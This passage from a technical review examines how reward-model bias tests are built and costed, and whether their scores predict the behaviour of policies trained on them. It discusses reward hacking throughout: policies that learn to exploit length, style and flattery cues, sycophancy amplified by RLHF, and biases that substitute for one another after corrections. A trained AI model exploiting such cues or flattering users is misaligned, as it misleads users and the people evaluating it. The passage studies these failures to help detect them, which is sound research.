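|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 | 2,400 | 120 | $1,800 |
| 25% | 1,600 | 4,800 | 240 | $3,600 |
| 10% | 4,000 | 12,000 | 600 | $9,000 |

These figures cover one reversed group. Ten groups at 25% survival would take 2,400 hours and cost $36,000. The aligned pairs used for comparison may also need to be judged.

Running automatic checks, such as token counts, before human judgement saves time without lowering the standard. If these checks remove half the candidates and half of the rest pass human judgement, the overall pass rate is still 25%, but people judge only 800 candidates, which takes 120 hours.

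The builder can also stop judging a candidate after the first rejection if the rule requires all three judges to confirm the intended answer. If the judges decide independently and each confirms 63% of candidates, 25% pass, and each candidate needs about two judgements on average. Stopping early therefore cuts the original 240 hours to about 162.

### Survival rates and editing times in published datasets

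| Dataset | Candidates | Kept | Survival rate | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 519 prompts | 129 | 25% | People checked the facts |
| RM-Bench, code | 984 prompts | 228 | 23% | Unit tests |
| RewardBench 2 | About 3,000 prompts | 1,865 | 62% | Mixed, much of it by hand |
| Revised film reviews | Crowdworkers' revisions | – | About 98% | Researchers read each one |
| Revised SNLI pairs | Crowdworkers' revisions | – | About 91% | Three workers, with researchers settling splits |

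The number of chat prompts remaining in RM-Bench is uncertain. Liu and colleagues report 183 in their text, which would be 35%, but 129 in their table. The smaller number is probably right, because the table's figures add up to 1,327, close to the total of 1,330 that Zhilin Wang (2025) gives in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*. Using 183 would make the total 1,381. The counts for mathematics also conflict, with 447 prompts collected but 529 kept, so they give no usable survival rate.

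RM-Bench's annotators had the fairly narrow task of checking facts, but most candidate prompts were still dropped, since both answers to a prompt had to pass. About the same share of code problems survived, but nobody had to read the rejected ones, because a program dropped each problem for which GPT-4o's sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong.

The 62% for RewardBench 2 understates how hard the checking was, because the 3,000 prompts had already passed a quality filter. Malik and colleagues then checked all 895 items in four of the six subsets by hand, and most items had four answers to read.

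A much larger share of examples survives when people edit a text towards a known label, but the editing takes time. Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edit for most of their contrast sets, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 edits. Edits to sentences for grammatical parsing took 15 minutes each.

Kaushik and colleagues report that revising a film review took about five minutes and revising a sentence took about four. They paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, and spent $10,778 in total on 11,504 usable revised items, or about 94 cents each. The pay for revising a film review was under $8 an hour. At $15 an hour, the same revision would cost $1.25.

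A reversed pair made by hand needs two edits. If each takes five minutes, they add ten minutes to the nine minutes of judging. If 25% of machine-made candidates survive, hand editing saves time only when more than about 53% of hand-edited pairs survive. It may still be worth doing for other reasons, such as avoiding a language model's style.

### Why open-ended answers cost more

Judges often disagree about which open-ended answer is better. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement rates from which we can calculate how many of their 100 pairs per feature would remain if each pair needed three identical verdicts.

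| Feature | Pairs with a majority for one answer | Pairs with a unanimous verdict | Judgements per unanimous pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 98 | 56 | 5 |
| Structure | 95 | 40 | 8 |
| Jargon | 91 | 29 | 10 |
| Flattery | 85 | 19 | 16 |
| Length | 89 | 14 | 21 |

The average is about 32% of pairs, not far above the 25% in the worked budget. These pairs differed mainly in style, so some disagreement is unsurprising, and pairs with a clear flaw in the worse answer should produce more agreement. But making the flaws obvious makes the test too easy. Some of the unanimous verdicts also favoured the version with the feature, so those pairs can't serve as reversed pairs.

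Requiring only a majority would keep far more pairs, at the price of more wrong labels.

Some questions also need expert readers, as the vagueness pairs did. If experts cost $60 an hour, the 240 hours in the worked budget would cost $14,400. Experts may also need longer than three minutes to check a technical answer.

Even fewer candidates survive when cues change together. Shortening an essay, for example, may also remove its headings and some of its useful detail. The builder can count headings automatically, but someone has to read the essay to notice the missing detail. Suppose 25% of candidates have a clear quality difference in the right direction, and 70% of those also match on every cue the builder wanted to hold fixed. Then 17.5% of candidates survive, and the builder needs about 2,290 of them instead of 1,600.

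### Cheaper checks and their errors

To label answers in the factuality subset of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models independently judge each answer's accuracy. They used a label only if both models gave the same verdict, and then spot-checked examples.

The value of agreement depends on how often the judges err and whether they make the same mistakes. If two judges are each wrong with probability e, independently, the share of wrong labels among the pairs on which they agree is

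e² / (e² + (1 − e)²).

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured judges' accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, both sampled from the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate judge, averaging 68%, with 86% on mathematics but only 54% on code. Its average was 59% with a different judging prompt. Two judges with 68% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 56% of pairs, and both would be wrong on 18% of those.

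Judges have improved since then. GPT-6 Astra reached about 90% on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, and if two judges at that level made independent errors, they would be wrong on only about 1% of the pairs they agreed on. But that accuracy was measured on checkable answers, and real judges' errors are not independent. Frick and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched 67.7% of human votes and a group of several judges matched 68.6%. Noise in the votes limits any judge's score, but the small gain also suggests that the judges shared many errors.

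Shared errors do the most damage when they involve the cue under test, because the judges then reject the pairs that would reveal the bias. A filter made of reward models can do the same. If two judges overvalue length and reject the same 40% of valid reversed pairs, a reward model with the same weakness would score 100% on the final test, although its accuracy on all the valid pairs is 60%. The language-model judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred flattering answers much more often than people did, so a flattery test could easily have this problem.

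Published benchmarks show signs of the problem. Zhilin Wang points out that GPT-4 alone labelled the RMB benchmark, on which GPT-4o came first and the best conventional reward model had been trained on GPT-4's labels. Wang also found an item in RewardBench 2's factuality subset where the answer marked as better lacked a word the prompt required, while the answers marked as worse included it.

A builder can estimate how often the machine labels are wrong by having people judge a random sample of the pairs. With three judgements per pair, 200 pairs take 30 hours. If 5% of the labels in the sample are wrong, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. The sample should include pairs that the machine judges rejected, or it will miss the valid reversed pairs among them.

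**Borrowing tasks with checkable answers** removes nearly all the human judging. Frick and colleagues took prompts from five existing benchmarks and sampled 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models. They kept prompts that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and labeled the answers using the benchmarks' own checks. This gave them 2,555 prompts with 81,760 answers.

Such a collection may already contain many reversed pairs. A baseline that picks the more verbose answer got only 31% of the programming pairs right, which suggests that the answer with the wrong program was longer in more than two thirds of them.

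The drawback of borrowed tasks is that a reward model may treat a cue differently in open-ended writing, and no measured error rate covers that difference. They also test the reward model where developers need it least because, as Zhilin Wang notes, developers can use a program directly in training wherever it can check answers.

Testing only the three riskiest cues instead of all ten cuts the cost by 70%, but it gives no information about the other seven. Liu and colleagues mention a reward model that strongly preferred bare code to code with an explanation, a bias that RM-Bench's styles do not cover.

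A small screen, like Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparison with human verdicts, can make the choice of cues less arbitrary. It takes only 100 counterfactual pairs and 300 judgements per cue. Screening ten cues would take 150 hours and fully testing the three worst would take another 720, for a total of 870 hours, compared with 2,400 for fully testing all ten. The screen can still miss a bias that appears only on certain kinds of prompt, and with 100 pairs its margin of error is up to 10 percentage points.

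For a first test, the most defensible way to cut costs is to run automatic checks before human judging and to limit the number of cues. Model judges can help find clear failures, such as answers that ignore the prompt, but people should judge the pairs where the models' own biases could determine the label.

### Upkeep

A published test becomes less useful as developers train on it or tune their models to it. The best score on the original RewardBench rose from 86% in March 2024 to over 95% by December. Zhilin Wang estimates that about 95% of the benchmark's labels are correct, so further gains may come from fitting its mistakes. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 correlated less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, a possible sign that those developers had tuned to the older test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page lists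 RewardBench 2 as not saturated, meaning it still separates strong models.

New prompts delay leakage. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions from real users, and its developers checked the prompts for overlap with 20 widely used evaluations. Frick and colleagues can refresh their human-preference data by collecting new votes on Chatbot Arena, but few builders have that option. A private test stays usable longer, but its sealed portion also needs replacing.

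Replacing half of a 400-pair test twice a year requires 400 new pairs, which takes another 240 hours a year under the original assumptions. Liu and colleagues note that their procedure works with any new language model, but chat answers need fresh human checks each time. The time needed may also rise as policies improve. If newer models make subtler errors and the survival rate halves to 12.5%, the same 400 pairs will take 480 hours.

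### Compared with best-of-N trials and training runs

Best-of-N trials take few resources when a program can grade the chosen answers. Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers per prompt once, then had 113 reward models rank the same answers. Each additional reward model only had to score the existing answers.

With open-ended prompts, people have to judge the results again for each reward model. Suppose three people each compare the chosen answer with a baseline answer on 400 prompts, at three minutes per comparison. That takes 60 hours per reward model, so judging four reward models takes as much reading time as the 240-hour reversed test. The reversed test can score any number of reward models without further judgements, until it needs refreshing.

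Training trials add computing costs. Malik and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models on a policy with 8 billion parameters. Frick and colleagues, who call full training trials "prohibitively expensive", tested only nine reward models to save money. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from a policy of the same size. Each reward model chose training pairs from the 128,000 answers, and the researchers trained one policy on each model's pairs. They then collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users on the nine trained policies and three unmodified models.

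At this scale, people's time probably costs more than computing. If each answer has 500 tokens and one GPU generates 10,000 tokens a second, generating all 128,000 answers takes less than two hours. Scoring and training take longer. But at three minutes per vote, the votes would require about 610 hours of reading, two and a half times as much as the reversed test, and would cost about $9,100 at $15 an hour.

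A larger policy needs more compute, but the reversed test takes no more time to read. For the same number of tokens, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of active parameters, so a policy with 100 times as many would need about 100 times as much compute to generate the answers and train on them.

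## How well test scores predict the trained model's quality

Running a reversed test takes less compute than training a policy on every candidate reward model, but the test is useful only if its scores predict how those policies would turn out. Higher overall accuracy might predict a better policy, and higher accuracy on reversed pairs might predict a policy whose answers show less of the cue. Most studies test the first prediction. Their results provide little evidence about the second, because a policy can get better at mathematics while its answers grow needlessly long.

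### Reversed accuracy and the policy's style

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction about cues directly with RM-Bench, which varies style and correctness separately. They took four reward models, each trained on 60,000 preference pairs from a different dataset, and the policy trained on each with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They compared each reward model's Hard accuracy on chat prompts with its policy's results on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that can adjust its scores for length and Markdown. Policies from reward models with higher Hard accuracy held up better under the adjustment.

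The result is in the expected direction, but four models provide very little evidence. Even if Hard accuracy had no effect, four policies would fall in exactly the predicted order one time in 24. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Having an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 would require about 20 reward models. The four reward models were also trained on very different data, including Stack Exchange posts and dialogues about harmful requests, so their policies could differ in style for reasons unrelated to Hard accuracy.

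Liu and colleagues also compared RM-Bench scores with the policies' results on mathematics, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), against 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. These p-values correspond to 12 data points, presumably four models in each of three subjects. Results from the same model are not independent, so the p-values understate the uncertainty. Even with 12 independent points, the 95% interval around 0.55 would run from about −0.03 to 0.85, which includes RewardBench's 0.21. The RM-Bench correlation also combines Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety with Normal accuracy for code, where Liu and colleagues expected all answers to share a style. Because it uses the policies' task performance, the correlation concerns their overall quality more than their style.

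Zang and colleagues audited reward models by measuring how much confidence each one loses under harmless changes such as typing errors or reformatting. They then took ten of these models, five with low risk scores and five with high ones, and trained two policies on each, one under ordinary conditions and the other with noisy prompts and stylised answers. GPT-4o compared the two policies' answers, with instructions to ignore style. The policy trained under noisy conditions won less often when the reward model had a higher risk score, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

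Comparing each policy with its own twin is a good control because it largely cancels differences in the reward models' general quality. However, choosing reward models from the two ends of the scale makes the correlation stronger. If every low-risk model had beaten every high-risk one and the order within each group had been random, the rank correlation would still have averaged about −0.76. The researchers also trained the policies on chat data from the benchmark used for the audit, so the result may not hold for new prompts. They measured the quality of the answers, not whether the policy had adopted the features that skewed its reward model's scores.

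### From a measured bias to the policy's behaviour

A study of sycophancy comes closer to testing whether a bias in the reward model predicts the same bias in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, first work out when optimisation makes a behaviour more common. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers to a prompt that agree with a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(score/β) over those answers, and m₀ the average over answers that correct the user. For the optimal policy under the RLHF objective,

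change in the share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀).

The policy agrees more often if m₁ is larger than m₀, and less often if it is smaller. The size of the change also depends on the starting policy, so the same bias in the reward model can seriously damage one policy and hardly affect another. Suppose agreeing answers always score 0.1 points higher than corrections and β = 0.1. A policy that agrees in 20% of its answers will move to about 40%, but one that agrees in 1% will only move to 2.7%.

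To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. They sampled 128 answers to each prompt, instructing the model to endorse the user's mistake in half of them and correct it in the rest, and scored the answers with public reward models. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then ran best-of-N sampling separately on these prompts and on the others. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often in the first group and less often in the second.

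Part of this result is nearly guaranteed, because best-of-N selects answers using the same scores that revealed the bias. But the experiment also showed that a bias measured on answers one model was instructed to write carried over to answers another policy wrote without those instructions. The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker. A PPO-trained policy agreed with users' mistakes more often than its starting model, but the researchers compared the two only across all prompts combined, so this does not show that the measured bias predicted where the policy would change.

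The average difference in scores can also mislead, because strong optimisation depends on the highest-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues show that a few very high-scoring agreeing answers can reverse the direction in which optimisation changes the rate of agreement. For example, suppose a policy agrees with the user in 20% of its answers. Nine in ten of those answers score below every correction, and the rest score above every correction. The reward model would score 90% on a reversed test that pairs corrections with agreeing answers. Best-of-4 sampling would lower the rate of agreement from 20% to about 8%, as expected from the test score. But best-of-16 would raise it to 28%, and best-of-100 to 87%, because a larger sample is more likely to contain one of the high-scoring agreeing answers.

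Reporting the largest margins by which reversed pairs fail, as well as how many fail, would help a builder notice this. It would also help to run best-of-N at several values of N and measure the cue in the selected answers, which needs no judgement of quality. The measurement should include related cues. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a correction for length is most likely to interact with sycophancy and expressed confidence, so a policy with shorter answers could still have become more flattering.

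### Overall accuracy predicts best-of-N better than reinforcement learning

The largest study of overall accuracy is Malik and colleagues' work on RewardBench 2. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, code, instruction following, factual knowledge, reasoning and chat. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they chose.

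This correlation is strong partly because the reward models range from poor to excellent. A developer usually chooses among a few good candidates. If their test scores had a third of the spread and the relationship were otherwise the same, the correlation would fall to about 0.5.

Among the subsets, Factuality correlated most strongly with the trained model's benchmark results, while Focus, the subset closest in design to a reversed test, had a lower correlation. Malik and colleagues explain that none of the seven benchmarks directly measures the skill that Focus tests. The same would apply to a reversed test for length. If the benchmarks don't penalize padding, a reward model that resists padding gets no credit for it, so a low correlation would not show that the test had failed.

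In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a higher test score brought no visible improvement past a fairly modest level. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 policy with PPO on each of 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. A version trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, scored 60.3. Low-scoring reward models tended to produce weaker policies. But among reward models that suited the policy, those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

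The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, across several training settings. This is a sensible way to measure what a reward model can achieve, but it hides any decline later in training, when a policy would be most likely to exploit a cue. Two reward models could look equally good at their best checkpoints even if one led to much worse answers soon afterwards.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found the same difference between best-of-N and PPO in a more controlled experiment:

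1. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each.
2. They treated one of the ten as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, then repeated this with each model in turn, giving 90 pairings.
3. They measured each copy's accuracy on RewardBench against the true reward.
4. They optimised a policy on the copy and another on the true reward, and compared how much each raised the true reward.

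The last step estimates policy regret, the improvement lost by optimising the wrong reward. If optimising the true reward raises it by 2 points and optimising the copy raises the true reward by 1.5, the policy has kept 75% of the possible gain. Accuracy had a rank correlation with the share of the gain kept of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The reward models and the policy all started from the same language model, so a mismatch between them cannot explain the lower correlation for PPO. But the 90 pairings come from only ten reward models, so they contain much less information than 90 independent results would.

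Wen and colleagues also describe what accuracy should predict in an ideal case, where a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Their equations then reduce to a simple rule:

share of a gain in score that is also a gain in true reward = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)).

At 75% accuracy, half of any gain is real, and at 90%, about 90% is. In best-of-N experiments, some reward models did not follow the expected relationship. Under strong optimisation, the true reward hardly declined for some pairings but dropped noticeably for others with similar accuracy.

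A cue such as length breaks the assumption of independent noise, because the error grows with a feature that the policy can keep adding. Random label flips do not create this kind of error, so the experiment does not show how well accuracy predicts the damage from a preference for length. The experiment could be repeated with planted cues of different strengths instead of flipped labels, measuring both the regret and how much of the cue appears in each policy's responses.

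Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy predicted regret slightly better with five answers per prompt than with two, and its correlation for PPO rose from 0.64 to 0.67. The most informative pairs for best-of-N compared middling answers with poor ones, while those for PPO compared very good answers with middling ones. They suggest that PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so errors among good answers matter more. A reversed test for reinforcement learning should therefore include pairs in which the worse answer is still fairly good, not only pairs in which it has glaring mistakes.

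One reinforcement learning study found a much stronger link between test scores and policy quality. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test of cultural knowledge, values, safety and language for ten cultures. They trained policies on 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu 3 model that Malik and colleagues used but with a different algorithm, GRPO. Accuracy on their test explained over 60% of the variation in the policies' results on cultural tasks, compared with less than 10% for a translated version of RewardBench.

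The contrast with RewardBench 2 is most likely because Zhang and colleagues' test and outcome measured the same narrow ability, although the algorithm and training prompts also differed. This favours specific tests, such as reversed tests, over general ones. But their test predicted the policies' performance even though they found that most of the reward models relied more on surface features, such as explicit cultural labels, than on the relevant cultural ideas.

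### Reward models and policies with different origins

The flat results in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs came from reward models that were well matched to the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different language models, and some of the highest scorers on RewardBench 2 often failed to improve the policy at all. Results also dropped when the two were trained on different prompts. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the KL penalty.

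Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked badly with the Tulu 3 policy, even though Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the published reward model. A team that does this has to run the reversed test again on its new reward model, because the published scores are for a different model.

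Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank answers from their own lineage slightly higher on average, as Fein and colleagues point out. When a policy and its reward model share an origin, part of the policy's rising score could therefore come from a familiar style. This preference can't explain the drops in the PPO runs, which Malik and colleagues measured on outside tasks, but it is a reason not to judge a matched pair by the reward model's own scores.

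The effect of lineage is also not universal. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, each reward model picked training pairs for a Llama 3.1 policy, and people then voted on the policies' answers. A reward model built on InternLM2, an unrelated language model, produced a policy rated 26 points above the starting model, while Skywork's reward model, built on Llama 3.1, produced one rated 2 points below the starting model. The experiment used DPO on answers sampled in advance. Lineage may matter more when the reward model has to score answers from a policy that is changing in response to it.

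### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

For reinforcement learning, a reward model's scores also have to differ enough to guide the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

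(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score. If the variance falls to an eighth, the minimum time doubles.

This can happen even at perfect accuracy. Suppose a policy usually writes one of three answers, which a reward model scores 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, from best to worst. The reward model gives low scores only to nonsense the policy never writes. It ranks every pair correctly, but training barely moves the policy towards the best answer. A second reward model scores the same three answers 0.9, 0.0 and 0.1. It misorders the last two, so it gets only two of the three pairs right, but it moves the policy quickly towards the best answer. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

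Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking. It keeps the top-ranked answer whether that answer scores 0.52 or 0.9, so a perfectly accurate reward model always leads to the best possible choice. This may be partly why accuracy predicts best-of-N results more reliably than reinforcement learning results.

The proof comparing reward models assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer. To check whether the conclusions hold for real language models, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They used an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five others on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers, and made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of these and the true reward, with all scores on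 a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

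Training on the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation depends heavily on the compressed model, which the researchers built to separate accuracy from variance, so it is not a general law. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models leveled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell.

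Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own trained the policy poorly. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from sampling test answers from the policy's starting model, but the reward models they compared differed only in how many labels were wrong, which should affect accuracy on any set of answers in much the same way. In practice, reward models differ in the data they learned from, as they did in Razin and colleagues' experiment, so it is safer to include the policy's own answers in the test.

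High variance does not guarantee a good policy, since a cue can produce it. In another experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most for every starting policy, but the true reward did not rise as much because the model was inaccurate. A correction that stops a reward model from rewarding length may also leave its scores closer together. Reversed accuracy would then improve while training slowed down, and a developer with a fixed budget might wrongly conclude that the correction had made the reward model worse at judging answers. Reporting the spread of scores on the policy's own answers alongside the reversed accuracy would help to distinguish slow training caused by low variance from poor results caused by an inaccurate reward model.

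The best reward model also depended on the starting policy in these experiments. Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen, because a reward model may separate one policy's answers well but barely separate another's. That could explain some of the lineage effect, although nobody has shown that it does.

### Human votes, averages and worst cases

Frick and colleagues, whose test is called Preference Proxy Evaluations, ran the only one of these comparisons in which people judged the policies. They trained each of the nine policies on pairs containing the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 16 and one from a randomly chosen rank.

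The policies' ratings on Chatbot Arena ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the starting model's rating was 1178. At those ratings, the best policy would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine reward models produced policies rated slightly below the starting model, though the differences were within the margin of error. The policy from the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, had the lowest rating.

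The researchers then looked for test measures that predicted these ratings. Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor, with a reported correlation of 77%. A reward model's ability to reproduce people's overall ranking of 20 chatbots was almost unrelated to the ratings. Among tasks with checkable answers, mathematics was the most informative subject. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, possibly because all nine reward models already scored near the top of that test.

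With nine reward models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Picking the best of many measures also inflates the result. For the human votes alone, Frick and colleagues examined 49 combinations of seven measures and seven categories of prompt. With nine models, the best of 49 independent measures unrelated to the ratings would still typically reach a correlation of about 0.7. The real measures overlap a great deal, so the inflation is smaller, but a new set of reward models would probably give a correlation below 0.77.

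One of their results supports using worst-group accuracy. They put a reward model's scores on six categories of prompt, such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts, on a common scale and compared different ways of summarising them. Summaries close to the lowest category score predicted the ratings better than the average or the highest score did, and for accuracy the correlation peaked at 0.80. They explain this by saying that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. A rise from 0.77 to 0.80 is negligible with nine models, so the evidence is that the same pattern appeared for nearly every measure. The result makes it more plausible that the lowest accuracy across reversed groups is useful, but it doesn't test this, because the categories were kinds of prompt rather than combinations of cues.

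Human votes are also an imperfect measure of quality, because voters like some of the cues that a reversed test treats as faults. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, accuracy on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on checkable answers predicted them as well as before. Accuracy on human votes had therefore probably predicted the original ratings partly through style.

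Five of the nine reward models are also among the 20 leading models on RM-Bench, which allows a rough comparison across the two studies. For these five, Hard accuracy has a correlation of −0.55 with their policies' ratings, whereas Liu and colleagues reported a correlation of +0.55 with task performance. Five models are too few to establish a negative relationship. But if reward models that resist style do produce policies with plainer answers, those policies could get lower ratings from unadjusted votes. A study of reversed tests should measure the cue in the policy's answers directly and judge quality separately.

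### The evidence by study

The ratings in the last column apply to the particular outcome in each row.

| Study | What it tested | Reward models | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Hard accuracy and the policy's dependence on style (PPO) | 4 | Higher accuracy went with less dependence on style | Very weak |
| Liu and colleagues | Hard or Normal accuracy and task performance (PPO) | 4 | Correlation 0.55, p = 0.07 | Very weak |
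| Zang and colleagues | Loss of confidence under harmless changes, and damage from noisy training (PPO) | 10, from the two extremes | Rank correlation −0.881 | Weak to moderate |
| Shapira and colleagues | Reward for agreeing with mistakes, and sycophancy in selected answers (best-of-N) | Several public models, with results split by prompt | The measured bias predicted the direction of change | Moderate for best-of-N, weak for reinforcement learning |
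| Malik and colleagues | Overall accuracy and task performance (best-of-16) | 113 | Correlation 0.87 | Strong |
| Malik and colleagues | Overall accuracy and task performance (PPO) | 17 | Similar results for all decent matched models, sharp drops for mismatched ones | Moderate |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on cultural questions and performance on cultural tasks (GRPO) | 17 | Over 60% of variation explained | Moderate |
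| Wen and colleagues | Overall accuracy and policy regret, with random label errors | 10, in 90 pairings | Rank correlation 0.75 for best-of-N, 0.61 for PPO | Moderate, but no cues involved |
| Razin and colleagues | Reward variance and early gain in true reward | 6 | Correlation 0.83 | Strong as theory, weak as a measured correlation |
| Frick and colleagues | Accuracy on human votes and people's ratings of the policy (DPO) | 9 | Correlation 0.77 | Weak to moderate |

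## Failures that appear only after training on the reward model

After a test shows that a reward model overvalues length, correcting the score can lead to a failure that Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Cues correlate with one another, and a policy trained on the corrected score can still gain from every cue that the correction left in place. For example, a policy that no longer earns anything for long answers may first drop its hedges, which take up words, and its answers will then sound more certain than they should. Developers can easily miss this because they usually check a correction on the test distribution, while the harm occurs on the policy distribution.

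### Six outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy trained on the original score with the policy trained on the corrected score. They check whether the true reward changed and whether the average level of any other cue changed.

| True reward | Other cues unchanged | Another cue changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
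| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The right-hand column includes only changes in cues. A gain in accuracy after a length correction doesn't count, because accuracy is part of the true reward. Changes in either direction count, so a policy that becomes less flattering after a length correction is included too. Averages always shift slightly in real data, so a change must exceed its margin of error to be included.

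### Four starting policies with the same test result

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true reward of every test answer.

The proof constructs a small artificial case. Each answer has three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality:

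true reward = quality

original score = length + confidence + quality

corrected score = confidence + quality.

In the test answers the three features are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The starting policy's answers have the same means and standard deviations, but their features can be correlated. When all the features are normally distributed, training under the RLHF objective gives

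average of a feature = (1/β) × sum over all features of (correlation with that feature × its weight in the score).

Rewarding length therefore also changes whatever goes with length in the starting policy's answers. The correction reduces the weight of length from 1 to 0, so

change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation of length and quality) / β.

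The table shows four starting policies, with β = 1.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the first row, the starting policy's longer answers tend to be worse, so rewarding length lowered quality and removing that reward improves it. In the last row, longer answers tend to be better, so removing the reward for length lowers quality. Test results can't be used to distinguish these rows because the test doesn't use the starting policy. The test answers, their features, both scores and the true reward are the same in all four rows, so accuracy, correlation with length and every other test result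 are also the same.

Confidence falls in the two middle rows, although the word "substitution" suggests it should rise. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5 instead of 0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the names of the outcomes would stay the same. That version is closer to the example of the dropped hedges.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common or that test scores are usually uninformative. Lamparth and colleagues chose the four starting policies to produce four different outcomes. Malik and colleagues found that test accuracy predicted best-of-N results well. Both findings can be true, because a score can be informative on average and still mislead a developer about a particular correction.

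The proof also assumes that the test answers differ from the starting policy's answers. If they come from the starting policy and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate the trained policy's averages by weighting each answer in proportion to e^(score/β). Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception but warn that the estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 point higher than another gets about 22,000 times its weight, so a few answers can determine the estimate.

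Measuring the true reward and every listed cue on both trained policies is enough to identify the outcome, according to a companion theorem that follows almost directly from the definitions. The theorem is hard to apply in practice because developers of open-ended systems can only estimate the true reward through human or machine judges.

The answers used to fit a correction can also matter. In one simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, the score depended on both length and its square. Changing only the average length of the answers used for fitting reversed the sign of the estimated length effect and switched the outcome between harmful substitution and success with a side effect.

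### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

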